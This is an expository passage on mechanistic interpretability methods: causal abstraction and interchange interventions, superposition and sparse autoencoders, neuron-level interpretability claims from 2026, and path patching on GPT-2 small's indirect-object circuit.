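Geiger and colleagues deal with both problems by treating the account and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the others. The network, which they call the low-level model L, has a variable for every activation, while the account, the high-level model H, may have only five or six.

An alignment connects the two models. For each variable X in the account, it picks out a set of activations, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that translates their values into a value of X. The sets may not overlap, and the account ignores any activations left over. (When a value is spread over many neurons, researchers first re-describe the activations in terms of new directions, and then pick from those.)

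The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

Here Lᵢ is the state of the network after the intervention, τ translates that state into the account's variables, and ω translates the intervention itself. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the account.

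This leaves open which changes to try. If researchers insert arbitrary numbers, the network may enter a state that no input would produce and that the account has no name for. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore use interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations in Π_X.
2. Run it on a base input, but replace the activations in Π_X with the recorded ones, and note the output.
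3. Do the same in the account: compute X from the source input, everything else from the base input, and note the output.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The procedure is activation patching with an exact prediction attached to every patch. Since the inserted activations come from a real input, the account determines what they ought to stand for. Researchers repeat the procedure for many pairs of inputs and report the share that agree:

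interchange intervention accuracy = pairs with matching outputs ÷ all pairs tested

If the source and the base are always the same input, the patch changes nothing and the accuracy tests only behavioural faithfulness. This accuracy is now a common measure of how faithful an account is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded faithfulness metric, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

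### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network correctly adds any three numbers a, b and c. According to account A, it computes a + b and then adds c. According to account B, it computes b + c and then adds a. Both accounts predict the right total for every input, so we cannot distinguish them by checking only the network's outputs.

Suppose researchers have found where a network seems to keep its intermediate sum. They can test this with an interchange intervention. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source input, they copy the activations at that location from the source run into the base run.

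| Account | Intermediate sum, from the source | Remaining number, from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a + b first | 4 + 5 = 9 | c = 3 | 12 |
| B: b + c first | 5 + 7 = 12 | a = 1 | 13 |

If the network outputs 12, account B is wrong about this place, and if it outputs 13, account A is wrong about it. An output of 6, the base input's own total, would mean the patch had no effect. An output of 16 would suggest that the place already holds the sum of all three numbers.

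The choice of inputs is easy to get wrong. Geiger and colleagues introduced the example in 2021 with (4, 5, 6) as the source, and then both accounts predict 12, because 4 + 5 + 3 = 1 + 5 + 6. Their purpose was to illustrate the method, for which this hardly matters, but the pair can't separate A from B. In general, with a′ and c′ for the source's numbers, the predictions differ only if

a′ − a ≠ c′ − c

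Even (4, 5, 7) doesn't distinguish all three possible orders of addition. A network that adds a and c first would output 4 + 7 + 2 = 13, the same as under account B. With (4, 6, 8) as the source, the three orders give different outputs, namely 13, 15 and 14.

An account's measured accuracy therefore depends on the pairs of inputs used to measure it. If account A is exactly right and researchers draw the numbers at random from 1 to 10, account B will still agree with the network by coincidence in 6.7% of patches at the same place. If every pair resembled (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), account B would score 100%.

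One successful patch is also far from enough to establish account A. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, and a second place in the network to hold c and pass the same test. The location is part of the claim, because a network might compute a + b in one place and b + c in another.

### The same task in a trained network

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then looked for each account's intermediate value with distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in a layer's activations that make the patches come out as the account predicts. (If such a search is too flexible, the test becomes too easy to pass, a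 concern that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes up.)

Pîslar and colleagues could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between these layers, "adding the first two numbers first" described the model more accurately than the other two orders, but still only partly. They think this order did better because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes the second number it can use the first but not the third.

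The only account that scored perfectly in every layer used the total itself as the intermediate value. It makes no claim about how the network arrives at the total, so nothing inside the network could contradict it. A perfect score therefore means little unless we know how much the account claims.

Lower scores are also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account that succeeds in 70% of patches is mostly right or a completely misleading description of a network that does something else. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which an account never fails, but by that standard a single failed patch counts as total failure.

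Their own approach assigns different inputs to different accounts and reports two numbers. Faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy. Strength is the share of inputs that they assign to an account with some internal structure:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the account with no internal claims ÷ all inputs)

A researcher can usually raise one number by lowering the other. On a second task, with 64 logic problems, no single account covered more than half of the inputs without a failed patch, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the procedure uses the patch results to decide which inputs go to which account. They measure how well the accounts can fit and do not test a claim made beforehand.

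An exact version of "GPT-2 adds the first two numbers first" is that, for every sum a + b + c of three numbers from 1 to 10, a 256-dimensional part of the model's activations at layer 7 holds a + b, and every patch to that part changes the answer as account A predicts. This exact claim turned out to be false, but almost any result could have been consistent with the vague version.

### Parts, activities and organisation

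Philosophers of science worked on mechanistic explanation in biology and neuroscience before anyone applied the idea to language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should use this work. They take from it a definition of a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon.

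In the ABABA example, the parts are the two attention heads, and the activities are labelling, matching and copying. The organisation matters just as much, because if both heads were in the same layer, they would run at the same time and the induction head would have no label to match on. A correct list of important heads is therefore not yet a mechanistic account.

Rabiza adds that mechanisms are nested, so a part at one level is itself a mechanism with smaller parts. An explanation stops at the parts that its users don't think need explaining. For example, an account of induction heads can stop at matrix multiplication, which everyone in the field already understands.

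An account may describe how a network could work without describing how it does work. A programmer could write a program that follows the account's steps, which would show that the steps are possible. Only evidence from a particular network can show whether that network follows them.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 might have learned to recognise a limited set of curved objects instead of curves in general. Olah and colleagues tested this possibility with artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves regardless of their colour or fill. They also built an artificial detector by hand, which Kästner and Crook regard as a severe test, one that the account would probably have failed if it were false. On its own, the artificial detector seems a slightly weaker test than they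 suggest, since two different circuits can respond alike. It is convincing mainly because the researchers had also followed the original's connections back to the input and copied its structure.

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should combine methods to break a behaviour into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the part of the network that performs each task (localisation), and put the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour (recomposition). They compare single methods to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity but can't show its structure. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label on an apple with the name of another object, CLIP identified the apple as that object. A heat map could show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond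 both to images and to written text, which explains the mistake and lets researchers predict others like it.

This takes more time and money than running a single method, and Kästner and Crook concede that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behaviour as irrelevant to mechanism, because unusual cases and patterns of failure can be signs of a particular algorithm. Suppose an adding network makes mistakes when an intermediate sum gets too large. The mistakes should cluster where a + b is large under account A, and where b + c is large under account B. Behaviour alone would then give some evidence about the order of addition, which it could not do if the network were always right.

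### Whether the standard depends on the interpreter

If people choose the level and precision of an explanation, there may seem to be no single standard for a good one. Williams and colleagues come close to this view. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, none of which is the one real level, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a single true way to divide up a network either. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and existing concepts. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than steering it roughly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that the features researchers extract with learned dictionaries are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

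Faithfulness isn't a matter of taste, because a person's purpose determines which question they ask but not the answer. Someone who only needs correct totals has no reason to care about accounts A and B. Someone who wants to edit the network so that it ignores c does, because under account B the network combines c with b before bringing in a. Once that person has chosen where to patch the network, the result is 12, 13 or something else, regardless of what they hoped for. They can decide that 95% accuracy is enough for their purpose, but they have to measure whether an account reaches it.

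Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a stronger reply. They think a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, and that an account is faithful to the extent that it matches this explanation. They defend this idea with their argument about miracles. That argument can't establish that only one account is close to the truth, but the standard doesn't require this. For example, "the network adds three numbers" and "the network adds a and b, then c" can both be true, at different levels of detail.

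The objection does identify a real danger, because researchers can choose the purpose after seeing the results. If account A fails on large numbers, they can say it was only meant for small ones. If it fails to predict exact outputs, they can switch to a metric that ignores small errors. Narrowing a claim is legitimate when researchers report how much they gave up, as Pîslar and colleagues do with their measure of strength. Otherwise, readers can trust the score only if the researchers fixed the behaviour, the inputs, the level and the precision before running the test.

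## Choosing the parts: neurons, attention heads or learned features

An account of a network can only mention the parts its author has divided the network into. For example, suppose a language model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". Researchers who work with attention heads can report which head carries information from "secretaries" to the position before the verb, but not what that information is. If they work with neurons or learned features, they may be able to add that one of these responds to plural subjects and raises the scores of plural verbs.

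The choice of parts also affects how long the account has to be. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that make verbs agree with their subjects. An MLP block computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to get a shorter list of numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of that shorter list as the parts. Using the neurons instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because each neuron goes through the nonlinear step separately, which makes training more likely to assign roles to single neurons. The matrix then mixes the neurons' activations, so no single entry of the result has to stand for anything.

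Accounts based on attention heads can be shorter than those based on neurons, because GPT-2 small has only 144 heads but 36,864 neurons. Heads also suit explanations of how information moves, as in the ABABA example. But one head can do different jobs in different texts, and an account based on heads leaves out the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer. Most of the debate over which parts to use is about how to divide the MLP blocks.

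### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A reader can't tell from that neuron's firing alone whether the network detected a cat. If such neurons are common, a circuit diagram made of neurons is very hard to read.

Superposition, in which features share neurons because there are more features than neurons, is a hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, because researchers observe polysemanticity and only infer superposition. The post gives three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, a layer of two neurons represents two features as perpendicular directions,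 each rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. A network might also represent a feature nonlinearly, for instance along a curve, or combine components without having separate features at all.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition. They built tiny networks that squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to restore it:

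h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Suppose that there are three features but h has only two numbers. The three directions can't all be at right angles, but they can point to the corners of a triangle, at (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). With b = 0, the network restores the features as follows:

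| Features present | h | Readings before ReLU | Restored features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 95% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one. If each is present in half of inputs, only 43% do. In both cases, the first number in h changes with all three features.

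In one experiment, Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the network five features of different importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer could in principle hold far more features than it has neurons.

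The argument shows that superposition is a good solution when features are rare and a network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues chose the features for their toy models, so their results can't show how many features a language model has or whether it has too few dimensions for them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store its features as overlapping directions, a second network might be able to recover them. This is the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which became the most popular tool in the field after 2023. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic turned up in Claude came from one. Researchers usually proceed like this:

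1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one place, such as the output of an MLP block.
2. An encoder turns each x into a much longer list f, whose entries are the activations of the learned features: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc). In the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for comparison, f was eight times as long as x.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction for each active feature: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.
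4. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to make a loss as small as possible: loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … ).
5. The researchers, or a language model working for them, read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label.

The first term of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second penalises it for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could reconstruct x almost perfectly, but with features that nobody can interpret. A very high λ would make it use hardly any features and reconstruct x badly. Some newer designs use an approach called TopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features.

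The triangle shows two problems the penalty can cause. If the autoencoder has exactly three features, with decoder directions at the three corners, it can reconstruct the activations (1, 0) exactly by setting f₁ to 1. The penalty makes f₁ slightly lower (0.95 if λ is 0.1), so the autoencoder understates the feature's strength. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the activations are (½, 0.87), and reconstructing them exactly takes f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 1, for a total of 2. A fourth feature with decoder direction (½, 0.87) could reconstruct them with a total of 1. So the loss favours a separate feature for "1 and 2 together", even though the toy network represents 1 and 2 as separate features. With real text, this might mean a feature for "red square" in place of one for "red" and one for "square".

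Arora and colleagues mention two related defects in learned features, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one general feature breaks up into several narrow ones. In absorption, a general feature stops responding in some cases because a more specific one responds instead. A feature labelled "words that start with S" might then fail to respond to "snake", and its label would not show this exception.

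### Why researchers lost confidence in them

Researchers can test a reconstruction by putting x̂ into the language model in place of x and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the share of the loss recovered, compared with deleting x. Suppose that a model's loss is 2.00, that deletion raises it to 10.00, and that the reconstruction raises it to 2.13. The autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss, but the remaining increase can still be substantial. If a similar model trained with a tenth of the computing power also has a loss of 2.13, the substitution worsens predictions as much as that reduction in training does.

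Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. A circuit needs autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Leo Gao, who had trained some of the largest autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly big. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), he and his colleagues had reported that an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the original compute. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Bushnaq that converting loss into compute is difficult because the right curve relating the two is hard to find, and guessed that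 autoencoders could be useful anyway.

The part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can still affect the network's output. Researchers who build circuits from learned features often add it back as an "error term", which makes the circuit's outputs match the network's but has no interpretation. Two accounts can have the same score for behavioural faithfulness even if one relies much more on its error term, so a reader should check how large that term is.

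*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether the features belong to the network or depend on the autoencoder's training run. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random seed. For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The older design with a penalty was more consistent than TopK. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activations but not a list of the features the model uses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history, also lists conflicting maps of the same AI among the disappointments of 2024 and 2025.

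A feature that appears in only one run may still correspond to something real, since each autoencoder might find a different part of a very large set of features. But when an account depends on a particular feature, researchers can train a second autoencoder and see whether it finds the feature too. This takes little effort considering how much such accounts rely on single features. A convincing label can't replace this check, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also find features that people can label.

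*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Nanda's team, did the most to change opinion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of data absent from its training set. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ also generalised worse than one trained on x, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to the task. The team cut back its work on the method, and Nanda answered "Basically" when an interviewer asked him in *White-box Methods for AI Control* whether they had given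 up on it.

Another benchmark, AxBench, tests methods for steering language models and detecting concepts in them. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts cites its finding that autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) objected in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. After they filtered these out, steering worked two to three times as well and was competitive with methods that train on labelled examples. This result supports using autoencoders for steering, but it also means that a feature's label, which is based on the inputs that activate it, can be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output.

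All these tests started with a concept the researchers already had in mind. Researchers who want to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe, and there is little reason to expect a general dictionary to do better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish this use from discovery in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An autoencoder can give researchers a hypothesis when they have none, for example that a dataset contains an accidental pattern or that two versions of a model differ unexpectedly. The researchers then have to test the hypothesis by other means.

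### Dividing up the weights

Neurons and learned features both divide a network's activations. Bushnaq and others have proposed dividing its weights instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long list θ and look for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. If the method works, each component is a piece of the computation, such as "copy the previous token", whereas an autoencoder feature only describes what the network represents at one point. Because the components must add up to the original weights, the method can avoid the error term that autoencoders leave. The first version needed a lot of compute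 and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) improved it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but they demonstrated the improvement on small toy networks, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on large language models.

### The 2026 case for neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable. Arora and colleagues were among those who doubted this. To find the neurons that matter for choosing between "have" and "has", they compared a sentence with its counterpart, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", and gave every neuron a score:

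score = (activation on the sentence − activation on the counterpart) × gradient

Here the gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right verb changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues then switched to a method called RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed while it computes the gradient, and the difference disappeared. They kept the about 200 neurons with the highest scores and replaced all others with their average activations, which preserved nearly all of the model's preference. On this task, learned features therefore had no advantage in sparsity, which had been one of the main reasons for using them.

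Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), went much further and argued that the classic evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata helped produce that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which a car detector in InceptionV1 connects to a set of neurons that mostly detect dogs. He and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars among the dog neurons, for later neurons to pick out again. If so, some later neurons should read this combination. Cammarata reports that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

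He explains the neuron that responds to cats and cars differently. According to an MIT Technology Review article, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, he found that it detects a V shape they share. That could explain the cat faces and the fronts of cars, though less obviously the cat legs.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another discouraging case, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks were more general, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the rule, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together instead. According to *David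 Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that layers stayed interpretable when Cammarata restricted them to very few neurons, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 and its descendants, and it removes an example that much of the field had relied on. It is less direct evidence about language models, which have to represent a far wider range of things.

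For those, Cammarata offers an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model computes a product of two terms:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, x is the block's input, and g and u are two lists of weights. Since the second term can have either sign, a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

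Earlier figures were much lower. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 points out of 14, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so nobody can attribute the increase to any one of them. Counting poles also raises the newer figure, because a neuron with one clear role in each direction now counts as two clean poles, even if the roles are unrelated.

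Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be to be left out of the audit. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool's output was also sometimes wrong. It listed an unrelated job for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

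Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting something related to its original target, then something related to that, and so on. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". However, a clever reader can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. His best defence is that he can watch neurons during training. If "diy" always appears between "iy" and "do it yourself", the neuron did develop through that chain, and if it doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

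### Testing the neurons and their descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements to accompany the essay, which Cammarata also co-wrote, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

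Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, the chosen experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Since weak activations seem to matter little, a description of a neuron can concentrate on the strong ones. The loss rose much less than it did with the 2024 reconstructions, even though neurons were set to zero in every layer at once. But this increase should also be converted to compute, a measure on which autoencoders did badly. In the made-up example above, where a rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.13 was equivalent to a tenfold cut in compute, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to cutting compute to about a third.

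Tigges and colleagues also looked at what each neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drive the activation and which later ones use it, rather than asking whether the texts share a topic, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

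Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined and tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model reads the description and a passage of text and predicts whether the neuron will fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because the description "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every western state. In the input synthesis test, a model uses the description to write new text. Some of the resulting passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This test guards against descriptions that only list the examples the agent has seen.

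Simulation is the most demanding of the tests. The researchers remove a neuron and measure the damage to the model. A second model, which has only the description, then guesses the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these guesses in place of the real values:

share recovered = damage that the guesses undo ÷ the most damage that could be undone

The guesses recovered 73% where the neurons were strongly active, which shows that a description can be more than plausible and contain most of what the network gets from the neuron. But this result is for one neuron at a time. A reader who relied on descriptions of thousands of neurons at once would miss about a quarter of each, and the errors could add up. Neurons need no reconstruction, but describing them in words is still an approximation.

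### How the number of neurons grows

All these sparsity figures came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without experts). It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

The share fell as models got larger, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the optimistic view. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep went up in spite of this. The same happened in every dense family:

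| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons, inneratom-ai also found that the Tigges rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

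Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look very selective (their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens), but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

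This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which concerns how many functions a neuron has, not how many neurons are active at once. It does show that "sparse" can mean either a small share of neurons or a small number of them, and the number is what matters to a person who has to read them. Testing the 90% figure is next on inneratom-ai's list.

The figure of 286,000 is consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because explaining one choice between two words takes far fewer parts than explaining everything the model does with a token. Arora and colleagues tested only whether the model preferred "have" to "has" in a sentence built from a template, and they set the remaining neurons to their averages, which preserves much of the general background. The other test sets neurons to zero and requires the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

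### Describable parts and understood computations

Other researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from enthusiasm to irritation. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along to the public than it is. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

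Potts's verdict seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues have published their measurements. Hilton's objection still holds, because the 90% and 0.01% figures refer to different quantities. The 90% is the share of parts that have one main function, while the 0.01% is a rough judgment of how much of the computation anyone can explain. That share of the computation could stay tiny even if every neuron had an accurate description.

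In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their paper *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A small language model wrote the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's by automated measures. They are useful for searching and steering the model, but they don't explain how its neurons work together to, for example, write a Python function.

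Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and one of its neurons tracks a + b while another tracks b + c. Even if both descriptions are perfect, they don't show whether the network computes its answer from the first neuron, the second, or each on different inputs. Only the connections and interventions can distinguish these possibilities. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) sees an earlier difficulty, which is that nobody has settled how to mark out a circuit. The essay treats deciding which neurons belong together as the main source of confusion.

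Readable neurons make circuits easier to trace, because researchers can work on the network itself without first training a substitute for it. Arora and colleagues tried this on questions that require a model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that represent the state, and could change the answer by changing these neurons' activations. Besides describing what the neurons represent, this account places the state between the city and the capital in the model's computation and predicts the effect of changing it.

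## Testing a circuit by intervention

If a circuit carries out a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when researchers disable the rest of the network and disappear when they disable the circuit. Most tests of circuits check one of these predictions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed a set of such tests while studying one behaviour of GPT-2 small, and the circuit they found is still used to try new methods.

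### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which ought to continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The sentences came from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the two names could come in either order. For each sentence, Wang and colleagues measured

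logit difference = score of the right name ("Mary") − score of the wrong name ("John")

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit that explains it may leave out how the model predicts that a name should come next.

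One way to solve the task is to find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does this. To test the claim, they also needed sentences where the procedure cannot work, so they filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so there is no right answer.

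### Activation patching and path patching

In activation patching, researchers run the model on an IOI sentence but replace one head's output with its output from the three-name sentence. If the logit difference drops, the head matters for the task. But the changed output can affect every later part of the model, so the drop doesn't show which parts used it. Patching a head that copies "Mary" into the model's output could cause the same drop as patching one that only directs another head's attention.

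Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate such cases. To find out whether a head h directly affects some receiver, for example the queries of a later head, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the IOI sentence and on the three-name sentence, and recorded the output of every head.
2. They ran it on the IOI sentence with h's output from the three-name sentence, and held every other head at its recorded IOI output. The receiver could then change only because of h.
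3. They recorded the receiver's new value.
4. They ran the IOI sentence once more, normally except that the receiver got the value from step 3, and measured the logit difference.

The MLP blocks recompute in step 2, so a "direct" path can still pass through them. Wang and colleagues started with the paths into the final scores and worked backwards, each time looking for heads that affect the heads they had just found.

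### The heads and what they do

Three heads near the end of the model strongly raise the logit difference. On average, they put 59% of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by passing names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads "name movers".

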